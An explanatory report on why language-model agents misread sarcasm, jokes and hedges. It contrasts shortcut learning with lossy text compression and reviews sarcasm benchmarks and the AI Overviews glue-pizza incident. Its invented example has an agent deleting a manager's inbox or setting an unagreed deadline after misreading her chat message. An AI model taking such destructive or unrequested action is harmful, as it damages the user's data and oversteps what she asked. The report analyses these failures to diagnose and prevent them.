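# Surface shortcuts, text compression and misread intent in language-model agents

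## What shortcuts, compression and misread intent mean

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change files, send messages or delete data. Agents now process email, chats, web pages and meeting transcripts, most of which people wrote for other people. Such text often contains jokes, polite questions that are really requests, and plans that nobody has agreed to yet. An agent sometimes takes a joke as advice, a question as an order or a tentative remark as a settled fact, and then acts on it.

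People often confuse two common explanations for why an agent misread a message. The model may have learned a shortcut in training, meaning a rule that gives the right answer on familiar text but the wrong one on this message, even with every word available. Or software may have shortened the text to save computation or space, so that some of the wording was gone by the time the agent acted. The two problems need different repairs, because retraining a model won't restore a deleted "maybe", and a bigger memory won't help if the model had the "maybe" in its input and went ahead anyway.

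### Literal meaning and intent

The literal meaning of a sentence is the meaning given by its words and grammar. Intent is what the writer wanted the reader to believe or do, and it may differ from the literal meaning. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies this difference. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) repeats the linguist Gerald Gazdar's deliberately crude definition of pragmatics as meaning minus truth conditions, or everything in a sentence's meaning except what determines whether it is true.

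Someone who sarcastically says "lovely weather" in a downpour means roughly the opposite and expects the listener to notice. In indirect requests, the intended meaning is closer to the literal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", which is phrased as a question, though the usual response is to close the door. Grice, a philosopher of language, started from the observation that conversation is mostly cooperative. Hearers assume that a remark serves some purpose, and when the literal reading would serve none, they look for a reading that does. He called the meaning they infer a conversational implicature. The philosopher John Searle described indirect requests as indirect speech acts, in which the speaker performs one act, such as making a request, by performing another, such as asking a question.

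Inferences about intent depend on circumstances. "Could you close the door?" is usually a request, but a physiotherapist who asks it of a patient with an injured shoulder may want to know whether the patient is able to. The words are the same in both cases, so no rule that looks at the words alone can get both right.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or commitment, such as "maybe", "I heard" or "we could aim for". Hedges are one way to mark modality, which is whether a text presents an event as possible, planned, required or already done. "We could ship on Friday", "we will ship on Friday", "we must ship on Friday" and "we shipped on Friday" describe one event with four modalities. Hedges should be easier to interpret than sarcasm because the qualification is stated, but they are also easy to lose. A sentence is usually still fluent without its "maybe", and nothing shows that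 a word was removed.

Gvoždiak doubts that theories in Grice's tradition suit language models, because those theories assume human speakers with human purposes. That question can stay open here. An agent has misread a message if its action fits a reading the writer did not intend, whatever went on inside the model.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as the real world. These rules predict the right answer on familiar data from incidental features, and fail when those features no longer go with the answer. In text, the incidental feature is often a surface cue, such as a keyword, the length of the message or an emoji, that a program can use without understanding what the writer meant.

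The best-known examples of shortcuts come from images. A network that seems to recognise cows fails when the cow stands on a beach, because it had relied heavily on the grass in other pictures. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

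Ordinary testing misses this because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so any accidental pattern in one also appears in the other. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network that sorts stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned position rather than shape. To tell whether a network has learned the shortcut or the intended rule, developers need test data that breaks the link between cue and answer. Training does not push the network towards the intended rule either, because under the usual measure of error a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

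In the classic study of shortcuts in language, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models had adopted a word-overlap rule, answering that the hypothesis follows if all its words occur in the premise. This rule correctly accepts the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but it also wrongly accepts it when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

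The training data encouraged this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it in MNLI, a standard collection with about 393,000 training pairs. Even the 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them had a negation only in the premise, and a model could get those right with another shortcut (answering "contradiction" when one side has a negation).

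The test has 30,000 pairs. In half of them, the word-overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. Four models with good scores on MNLI, including BERT, then among the best language models, got less than 10% of that half right in most cases, while random guessing would get 50%. People also made mistakes on the test, with online workers averaging 76% and three linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well whichever answer was correct, so the word-overlap rule probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

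In one group of pairs, the premise contains a hedge, as in "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not imply that the artists saw the authors. Three of the models got none of these pairs right, and BERT got 8%. The models were given the uncompressed premise, with "probably" as its first word.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs of the same construction, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and the failure largely went away. This suggests that the training data caused the failure more than a limit of the networks did, although the improvement did not always carry over to sentence types left out of the retraining.

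*UNMASK* (2026) confirms the old result for BERT, which with ordinary training scores between about 1% and 10% on the three kinds of trap. Larger models do far better. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 got all the plain word-overlap traps right. It got 73.5% where the hypothesis copied a run of consecutive words from the premise, and 80% where it copied a whole clause. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped models in general but had mixed effects on GPT-4, whose score rose to 94% on the copied clauses and fell to 61.3% on the copied runs.

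Models mostly no longer rely on the word-overlap rule, but they still learn shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest version then scored 0.93 whether the researchers replaced the key words with synonyms or with antonyms, as long as the pattern stayed the same. When they put the same facts into another subject's pattern, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40. They also report a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this is not typical, since accuracy on such nonsense never passed 0.28 in the training experiment.

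A more everyday example spread on social media in February 2026. Someone asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the same question at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models' preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car isn't needed. The need to bring the car only shifted the whole curve down. If the models had treated the car as essential, they would have preferred driving at every distance. The prompt was only a couple of short sentences, so missing text cannot explain the error.

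### Where compression happens

In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, such errors are not caused by the model skimming or compressing its input to save compute, though that is a common explanation.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the model can take in at once. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes three further vectors for each token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Attention is the step that relates tokens to one another. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights:

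aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens m up to i. The output for token i is the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight aᵢⱼ. Since an exponential is never zero, every earlier token gets some weight, and no step in the procedure drops "maybe" to save work. An input of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 50 million query-key comparisons in each attention unit of each layer, more than a program that skimmed would make.

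A word's weight can still be so small that the word makes no difference to the output, but this results from what the model learned and so belongs with shortcuts. A model also condenses a text in a loose sense, because each next word depends on a vector of fixed size, but it still does the full computation and all the earlier tokens remain available. Some models depart from the standard design and have layers that attend only to recent tokens or to a selected subset. The common account is more accurate for those layers.

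The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as it goes. The software therefore stores them in a KV cache and reuses them for each new token. A complete cache avoids repeated work without losing information, but it takes up a lot of memory. For example, a model might have 32 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, and vectors of 128 numbers at two bytes each. Its cache would need 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens.

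That is one reason why engineers compress, and the cache is one of four places where they do it.

| What they shorten | How | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| The KV cache | Software discards some stored keys and values, or stores them less precisely | Memory, and the time to read it for each new token |
| The prompt (prompt compression) | A program shortens the input before the model reads it, often by deleting tokens it scores as unimportant | Computation on the input, and the price of input tokens |
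| The conversation history (compaction) | The agent's software replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary, when the context window fills | Room in the window, so that a long task can continue |
| Stored memory (memory consolidation) | A model rewrites conversations into short notes, which the agent retrieves in later sessions | Storage, and the tokens needed to reload old conversations |

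When software trims the cache, the model has usually processed every token once already, but it loses access to some of them later. Tokens deleted from the prompt never reach the model. After compaction or consolidation, the agent works from new sentences instead of the originals, unless its developers have given it a way to look the originals up. All four methods are engineering decisions separate from how the model itself works, and a researcher with access to the system can usually switch them off.

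### An invented message

In an invented example, a manager learns from a colleague that the spam filter let through another 300 messages overnight. She writes in the team chat, "Great, let's just delete the whole inbox. Maybe we could aim for Friday for the draft?" An agent with access to her mail and calendar reads the chat.

A sensible assistant would not delete anything. The colleague's news makes it fairly clear that the remark about the inbox is exasperation. Without that news, the assistant would only be guessing that she was sarcastic, and it would ask before deleting her mail. The remark about Friday is a tentative proposal, phrased as a question and softened by "maybe", "could" and "aim for". At most, the assistant might ask the others whether Friday suits them, but it would not enter a deadline.

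Now suppose the agent has the whole thread, including every hedge, and deletes the inbox anyway. In its training data, "let's" followed by a verb and an object was nearly always a real request, and the model followed that pattern. Or it puts "Draft due" in Friday's calendar because a task next to a weekday usually meant a deadline. A shortcut can also produce the right result by accident. A model that treats any "Great," before a drastic proposal as sarcasm would leave the inbox alone here, but it would also ignore the same wording from a manager who really was closing an old account.

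Compression can also cause this damage. Suppose the thread grew long and compaction reduced it to "Manager wants inbox deleted. Draft due Friday." An agent that then deletes the inbox has followed the text it had. Being good at recognising sarcasm would not help it, because compaction removed the colleague's news, the "Great" and the "maybe".

The two causes can also combine. A model with access to the full thread usually writes the summary. If it takes the joke literally, it misreads complete text, and compaction then removes the evidence that could have corrected the error. Prompt compression by deleting tokens is more mechanical. It can drop "maybe" because a scoring program rated the word unimportant, even if no model misread the message.

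### Telling the causes apart

The most direct evidence comes from running the same model on the same task many times with the full text and many times with the compressed text, since a model's output varies from run to run. If p is the share of runs with the correct action on the full text and c is the share on the compressed text, then p − c is the drop caused by compression, and 1 − p is the error that needs another explanation, because nothing was missing. With invented numbers, if the agent leaves the inbox intact in 90 of 100 runs with the whole thread and in 40 of 100 with the summary, then 10 failures per 100 runs occur even with the full text, and the summary accounts for another 50.

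A summary differs from the original in more ways than one lost hedge, so restoring one phrase at a time helps show which change caused an error. If restoring "maybe" to the note stops the agent from entering a deadline, the loss of that word caused the error. Testing the summariser by itself helps for the same reason.

A model can fail on the full text without relying on a shortcut. In a long thread, it may be unable to find the message that settles the meaning, or it may find the message and not use it. *MWE-ECL* (2026), which tests how models interpret phrases given earlier context, helps separate these cases. One question checks whether the model can identify the earlier scenario, and another checks whether it interprets the phrase accordingly. A model that passes only the first check could identify the context but did not use it correctly to interpret the phrase.

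A test for a shortcut has to change the fact that matters and keep the cue the same. Li and colleagues ran such a test with 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes a practical obstacle and reverses the action that people prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the action suited to the obstacle in 18% of trials where the obstacle was gone, against about 10% for human raters. Trials with the obstacle alone would have made its reasoning look perfect, because it never missed an obstacle that was there. Nine of the ten models were worse than the raters at changing their answer when the facts changed. An equivalent test for the inbox message would keep her words and change the situation, so that she is joking in one version and means it in the other.

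The choice of test items matters too, because a good score on shortened text may only show that the items were easy to guess. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from inference problems. This has the same form as the comparison above, though the purpose was not to save space. They measured what share of each system's above-chance score remained. With chance at 33%, for example, a drop from 90% to 60% correct leaves a little under half. On MNLI, systems that answer without first reasoning kept 36–72%, although people find many of the items difficult or impossible without the nouns. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same systems kept only 14–29%.

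One explanation is that the models had seen MNLI in training and remembered it. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis assembled 368 new problems that no model could have seen, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their score on the MNLI-style problems (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, so that cue words such as "not" were gone, all seven models that took this test kept more of their score on the cue-free problems. A single volunteer checked most of the problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but every model tested showed the same pattern. With nothing removed, the models got 93–98% of the cue-free problems right. A model that can draw an inference can therefore still score points through a shortcut when one is available, so a compression test needs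 items that nobody can answer without the deleted words.

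## Sarcasm tests that models pass by surface cues

A typical sarcasm test shows a system a sentence, sometimes with a picture or a recording, and asks whether it is sarcastic. Two kinds of system take these tests. A trained classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and can only output a label. A large language model has general training and answers a question posed in words, usually without seeing labelled examples first. *SarcasmBench* (2024) found that language models still trailed classifiers across six datasets.

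Many sarcasm datasets contain cues that give the label away, so a model can score higher without understanding sarcasm any better. The language models discussed below received the whole message, so compression cannot explain their errors.

### Machine-written sarcasm

Collecting sarcasm from people is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models write the test sentences. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) report in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* that models reach near-perfect accuracy on such sentences but do no better than random guessing on human speech. They attribute the gap to a shortcut based on how predictable generated text is.

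Entropy measures how predictable the next word is. A language model gives each possible next word w a probability p(w), and the entropy of the prediction is H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w). If one word has a probability of 90% and another 10%, H is about 0.47 bits. If eight words are equally likely, H is 3 bits. Generated text tends to have low entropy because the program that writes it favours probable words.

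Mahato and colleagues combined an entropy analysis with a study of hidden states, the vectors that a model computes between its input and its answer. The geometry of these vectors can show what kinds of sentence the model groups together. They also used causal interventions, changing one thing and checking whether the answer changed. The interventions matter most for the claim because entropy and geometry can show that predictability is correlated with the answers, but not that it produces them.

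Predictability can separate sarcastic from sincere sentences only if it differs between the two classes. It won't differ if one program wrote both in the same way. It might differ if a program wrote the sarcasm to a formula, opening half its examples with "Oh, great", or if the dataset combines sarcasm written by people with sincere text written by a machine.

Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, took 1,000 images that people had posted with sarcastic captions and gave each image two more captions. One was a literal description written by a language model. The other came from a similar-looking image, so it clashed with the picture without anyone intending a joke. They then trained a BERT-based classifier on the captions alone. It labelled 99.6% of the captions correctly, while human annotators who saw the images labelled 85.8% of a sample correctly. The classifier could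 not have used the relation between picture and caption, and probably relied on the difference in style between tweets and generated descriptions.

Machine-written text may also be easier to classify in general. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) found that sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, became more accurate when an AI had paraphrased the human original. Some drop in accuracy from machine-written to human sarcasm is therefore unsurprising. But a drop to chance is much larger, and is consistent with the model having learned little about sarcasm from the generated examples.

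### Added words and hashtags

Mukhametsharip and colleagues also tested four open vision-language models (large language models that accept images). They inserted a misleading cue into non-sarcastic captions and left the images unchanged, so the correct answer was still "no". The cues were explicit words such as "ironic", social-media habits such as hashtags, and the sort of text that appears inside pictures.

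LLaVA-v1.6 correctly rejected 85.9% of the mismatched captions before the cues were added, 50.7% after the style cues, 40.4% after the explicit words and 9.4% after the image-text cues. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 99.3% to between 76% and 88%. The other two models, InternVL2.5 and Idefics2, hardly changed, but they also answered "no" to all but 8–10% of the sarcastic captions, so the cues had little chance of changing their answers.

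The opposite experiment, which removed cues from sarcastic captions, is harder to interpret. Only 19 captions contained an explicit word to remove. LLaVA's recognition of sarcasm also rose from 62.5% on all sarcastic captions to above 95% on those with a cue removed, whereas it should have fallen if the cues had been helping. The captions that contained cues probably differed from the rest in other ways. The insertion experiment, which covered all 1,000 captions of the type, is better evidence.

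Some of the errors come from the threshold a model uses for answering "yes". Qwen2.5-VL gave a sarcastic caption a higher sarcasm score than a mismatched one about 90% of the time, yet it answered "yes" to only 13.9% of the sarcastic captions. Changing the threshold would help, although the scores may themselves reflect caption style. LLaVA judged both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption correctly for 50.6% of the images when it saw the image, and for 71.6% when it didn't.

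The error analysis in *Commander-GPT* (2025) notes a similar habit in one prompting method, which tended to treat hashtags as signs of sarcasm. Early social-media datasets may have encouraged this, because their hashtags and emojis correlated with the sarcasm label. But the analysis also found models that took sarcasm literally. One method missed the sarcasm in "the pa welcome center is hopping today", where "hopping" mocks a place that is probably quiet.

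### Text length

Length is a cruder cue. In an invented set of 200 forum posts, half are sarcastic. Of the 100 sarcastic posts, 90 have fewer than 50 words, and of the 100 sincere posts, 85 have 50 or more. A rule that labels every post under 50 words sarcastic gets 90 + 85 = 175 posts right, or 87.5%. On a set of 200 tweets, again half sarcastic but all under 50 words, the same rule labels every tweet sarcastic and gets 100 right, or 50%, which is chance.

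On a dataset split evenly between sarcastic and sincere texts, a rule that labels short texts sarcastic and all others sincere has an accuracy of ½ + ½(s − t), where s is the share of sarcastic texts that are short and t is the share of sincere texts that are short. The rule beats guessing only when s is greater than t, and that difference may only reflect the data collection method.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, reports a similar pattern in Urdu news. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa to separate fake articles from real ones, using two collections. In the first, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. In the second, both kinds averaged about 160–170 words. After training on the first collection, the classifier labelled 13,350 of the second collection's 13,388 articles fake, for an accuracy of 50.1%. When trained on the second collection and tested on the first, it scored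 77.3%.

Length could explain this, but the evidence is incomplete. When Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words and retrained the classifier, accuracy on held-out articles from that collection fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%, so the classifier clearly had other features to use. The study did not test the classifier trained on shortened articles against the second collection, which would have been more informative.

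For sarcasm, the case for a length shortcut is weaker still. The same type of classifier scored 68.5% on tweets after training on tweets and 64.0% after training on forum posts, so much of what it learned from the posts carried over. Haroon also lists a collapse in the other direction, from tweets to forum posts, but states elsewhere that a technical error prevented that run. Length would be an unlikely explanation anyway, because sarcastic and sincere tweets in the collection both average about 14 words, so length could hardly have helped the classifier in training.

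These scores show that a trained classifier can detect human-written sarcasm better than chance. The collapse that Mahato and colleagues report is therefore probably due more to training and testing on generated text than to human sarcasm being too hard for classifiers to detect.

### Laughter, pitch and pauses

In MUStARD++, a widely used collection of 1,202 sitcom clips, half of them sarcastic, laughter follows many of the sarcastic lines but few of the sincere ones. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, found that the accuracy of SpeechPrompt v2, a pretrained speech model rather than a general-purpose language model, fell from 78.33% with the laughter to 63.03% without it. They removed the laughter by trimming each clip to start at the first word and end at the last. This also removed any other sound before and after the words,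 so laughter may not account for the entire drop.

The collection contains other cues to sarcasm. Some characters are sarcastic far more often than others, so a model can use the speaker's identity to guess. Annotators also labelled each speaker's displayed and underlying emotions. These two labels differ in 99% of sarcastic clips and 5.3% of sincere ones, so a rule that called a clip sarcastic whenever they differed would be right about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues removed the speaker and emotion labels from their rebuilt version because real remarks don't come with them.

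Language models that process speech can also take an expressive voice as a sign of sarcasm. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, on clips from MUStARD++ and from Chinese stand-up comedy. When Qwen3-Omni received the recording as well as the transcript, it missed less sarcasm, but the share of all clips that it wrongly labelled sarcastic rose by about 9 percentage points in each language. The sincere clips that were mislabelled tended to have higher pitch and more frequent or less regular pauses. In the English clips, real sarcasm had lower pitch than sincere speech, and loudness was its strongest sign.

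To test whether pitch and pauses caused the errors, the researchers altered sincere clips that the models had classified correctly. They raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened pauses without changing the words. The Qwen models then classified 34–61% of the English clips and 19–41% of the Chinese clips as sarcastic. The highest rate came from Qwen3-Omni when it was given a transcript and a muffled recording with mostly unintelligible words. The same alterations changed 5–17% of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's answers, so the weakness also exists outside the Qwen family, although it was much smaller in Gemini.

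People might also hear some of the altered clips as sarcastic. Chen and colleagues cite research in which English listeners rated speech as more sarcastic when it lasted longer and had altered pitch. But people and models seem to weigh the cues differently. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) found that listeners relied mainly on loudness when judging synthetic speech, while a speech-capable model gave higher sarcasm scores to slowed speech.

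### Sarcasm in context

An agent usually sees a sentence with some of the conversation around it, not in isolation. Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, tested irony, which includes sarcasm, in short stories that supply the situation. They compared 300 people with ten large language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one story, two singers perform in an opera, and afterwards one tells the other, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The researchers kept that line and changed how the evening had gone.

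People judged irony correctly 74.6% of the time and the models 68.9%. But the models were right more often about what the speaker really thought (96.7%, against 90.0% for people). This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Mahato and colleagues that models are "semantically blind" to the cues that irony depends on, at least for these models and stories.

Their main fault was to see irony too often. Guo and colleagues separated this from the ability to tell ironic and sincere remarks apart, using two quantities from signal detection theory:

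d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

H is the share of ironic remarks called ironic, F is the share of other remarks called ironic, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A larger d′ means better separation, and a negative c means the judge tends to answer "ironic". People had d′ = 1.42 and c = −0.41, so z(F) = −c − d′/2 = −0.30, which means they wrongly called about 38% of the other remarks ironic. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated the two kinds better, with d′ = 2.07. However, the models' values of c lay between −1.33 and −1.65, and at those values Gemini would wrongly call about 62–73% of the other remarks ironic.

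Guo and colleagues suspect that the models take a shortcut, treating any clash between a bad situation and a cheerful remark as irony. One version of the opera story tests this well. The singer makes the same remark to a strict director who may dismiss performers for mistakes. She is lying to avoid blame, and she wants him to believe her. The models rated her wish to be believed much higher in this version, but they lowered their irony ratings much less than people did, whose ratings fell a great deal. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 that reasons before it answers showed broadly the same pattern.

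The test used only ten basic stories, which the researchers translated into Chinese, and newer models may do better. The models mistook sincere remarks for sarcasm, which is the opposite of taking the inbox joke literally and could lead an agent to ignore a sincere instruction.

### Where people disagree

Neither group in the opera test came near 100%, and human labels are uncertain elsewhere too. The two annotators in *PragMatch* agreed on 77.5% of sarcasm judgements. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.618, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since two careful people disagreed on more than a fifth of the items, some of a model's "errors" are probably defensible readings.

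Jang and Frassinelli (2025), in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, compared labels from speakers, who know what they meant, with labels from observers. Language models did worse on remarks that observers disagreed about. A program asked for a sarcastic sentence probably writes an obvious one, whereas people often rely on tone or shared history that the dataset leaves out. Some of the gap between machine-written and human sarcasm may therefore come from ambiguous human examples.

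Which systems score well also depends on whose label counts as correct. Generative models, the type that agents use, did better against the speakers' labels, while encoder-only models such as BERT did better against the observers'. The speaker's label matters more for an agent, which is supposed to do what the writer meant. A benchmark that uses only observers' labels may understate how well a generative model recovers that intent, and it would give an agent credit for making the same mistake as an observer.

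### Labels and actions

*Sarc7* (2025), a benchmark that divides sarcasm into seven types, raises the reasonable concern that an AI collaborator could underreact or overreact if it misreads sarcasm. A labelling test doesn't measure that risk, because asking directly whether a remark is sarcastic prompts the model to look for a second meaning. An agent reading the manager's message about the inbox has a task to finish and isn't asked that question, so it might call the delete tool even if it would label the message sarcastic when asked.

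Accuracy also counts a missed joke and a false alarm as one error each, even though deleting an inbox because of a joke is much worse than asking a needless question about a sincere request. And a yes-or-no sarcasm test gives an agent no credit for asking when it is unsure.

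## Jokes and sarcasm in web pages that an AI takes at face value

In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews across the United States. The feature puts an answer written by a language model above the ordinary search results. Fortune (2024) reported that within days, some people who searched for ways to keep cheese on a pizza saw a suggestion to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* describes another answer from the same month, which said geologists recommend eating one rock a day.

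Nobody had asked the model about sarcasm. It had a cooking question to answer, and a joke was part of the material it received.

### From a Reddit post to cooking advice

The advice to add glue to sauce came from Reddit. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traces it to a user called Fucksmith, who 11 years earlier had recommended "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make sauce tackier. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for data, but that deal may have had little to do with the error, because the post was on the open web and a search engine could find it without a licence.

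Google's own explanation also points to search. PPC Land dates it to 30 May 2024 and attributes it to Liz Reid, then the head of Search. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, the model works with the company's web ranking systems rather than answering from its training data alone, and Google built it to show only information that top web results support. In this general design, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program (the retriever) finds pages that match the query, and a language model writes an answer from their text. Fucksmith's post matched the query well because it dealt with the same problem and gave a quantity.

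Google says that the feature generally doesn't make things up, and attributes most errors to a misread query, a misread nuance of language or a lack of good pages on the subject. It blames the glue answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums. The answer about eating rocks was partly due to a lack of good pages. Hardly anyone had ever searched for how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discuss it. One of the only pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the overview linked to it.

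Compression probably did not cause the glue answer. The answer kept the post's quantity and the word "non-toxic", so the model seems to have had the post's wording or something very close to it. It may not have had the username or the replies, which could have made the joke more obvious, though a person would know without the replies that glue doesn't belong in food. Outsiders can't check this because, as Webb (2026) notes in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, they still don't know exactly what text the model receives for each overview.

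The viral examples don't show how often such errors happened. Google says many of the screenshots were faked, including some with dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy, but it acknowledges that the answers about glue and rocks were real.

### What Google changed

Google reported more than a dozen technical changes. It limited satire and humour in overviews, as well as the use of forum posts and other user-written content in answers that could give misleading advice. It also got better at detecting nonsensical queries that should not get an overview, and restricted overviews for kinds of query where they had not been helpful.

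These changes mostly keep jokes away from the model or stop it from answering. None of the published examples improves how the model interprets a joke that gets through. This may still be a sensible way to fix a search engine, since blocking a doubtful source is easier than teaching a model every kind of humour. An agent that reads its owner's messages can't be fixed the same way, because it has to read whatever her colleagues write.

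Filters also fail when a joke has spread to pages that repeat it seriously. In 2020 the Welsh journalist Ben Black published an April Fools' story claiming that the town of Cwmbran held the world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked it as a prank the same afternoon, but a national news site copied it the next day. The BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* reports that Black found the claim in an AI Overview in April 2025. His screenshot shows the overview above an article from a learner-driver website that repeats the story. If the model worked from a copy like that, the text contained no sign of a joke, and only checking the claim against another source would have helped.

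### How reliable the feature is in 2026

At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews on 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025, when the feature used Gemini 2, to 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded it to Gemini 3. Reddit was the fourth most cited source, so forum posts still reach the answers regularly.

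A correct answer can still be hard to verify. Webb reports that Oumi could assess both the answers and their citations for 1,609 of the newer overviews. Of these, 39% were correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Another 52% were correct but included at least one claim that the cited pages did not support.

Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people normally search for. The errors probably don't change the accuracy figure much, since Gemini models' scores on a corrected version of the questions are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. Oumi used AI models as judges, and its staff verified only a small sample by hand. It also sells tools for building models like the one that checked the citations.

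The choice of questions matters more for jokes. A factual question with an established answer will usually lead to serious pages, but the query that produced the rocks answer had almost none. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an overview still repeats a joke as fact.

### Testing models on sarcastic sources

*Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models take sarcastic passages at face value. The experiment used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that comes with 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, a retriever picked the 200 best-matching passages, and a language model, Llama 3 70B, rewrote them in two ways. One version kept the facts and added a sarcastic tone. For the other, the model first changed some of the facts, including the answer to the question if the passage contained it, and then added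 the sarcasm.

The researchers gave 11 other models ten passages per question and counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer. They tested each of four conditions with both a plain prompt and one that warned the model about tone. The warning came with a label marking each passage as sarcastic or not. In one run the labels were always right, and in another a small classifier produced them, as it would in a real product.

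| Passages the model received | Plain prompt | Warning, correct labels | Warning, classifier's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 44.9% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| All sarcastic, with the facts intact | 45.1% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Mixed, with a false sarcastic passage placed before each of the first two correct ones | 39.7% | 40.9% | 40.5% |
| Chosen by the retriever after the false sarcastic passages joined the collection | 41.2% | 42.2% | 42.0% |

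Sarcasm by itself made almost no difference to average accuracy, which was 44.9% on the original passages and 45.1% on the sarcastic ones. Accuracy fell only when the sarcastic passages were also false, by 5.2 points when the researchers placed them and by 3.7 points when the retriever did.

Reichman and colleagues conclude that models often fail to treat sarcasm as a sign that a passage is inaccurate. The table alone can't establish that, because it includes no false passages in a neutral tone. A model may also repeat a wrong date from a neutral paragraph, so the false facts alone could explain the drop.

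The order of the passages also mattered. For the smallest Llama 2 model, accuracy was 41.4% when the false passage came before the correct one and 45.5% when it came after, almost the same as the 45.6% on the original passages.

The experiment's sarcasm also differs from Fucksmith's. His post is absurd, and a reader who gets the joke knows not to follow it. In the experiment, a program changed a few details and added a mocking tone, and a reader can't tell from the tone which details are wrong. A model could still have done well in the two conditions with false passages by ignoring everything sarcastic, since the correct answers were in the neutral passages. That rule would be a shortcut too, and it would fail where every passage was sarcastic and true.

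### Warning the model, or removing the tone

With the classifier's labels, the warning raised average accuracy by 0.8 points in each of the two conditions with false passages, but its effect varied widely between models. In the condition where the researchers had placed the false passages, the smallest Llama 2 model improved from 41.4% to 48.2%, while the largest fell from 45.0% to 42.7%.

Some of the improvement was unrelated to sarcasm. The warning without any labels raised the smallest Llama 2 model's accuracy by 4.4 points on the mixed passages, but also by 3.6 points on the original Wikipedia text, which wasn't sarcastic. Telling the model to think about what a writer meant may have just made it read more carefully.

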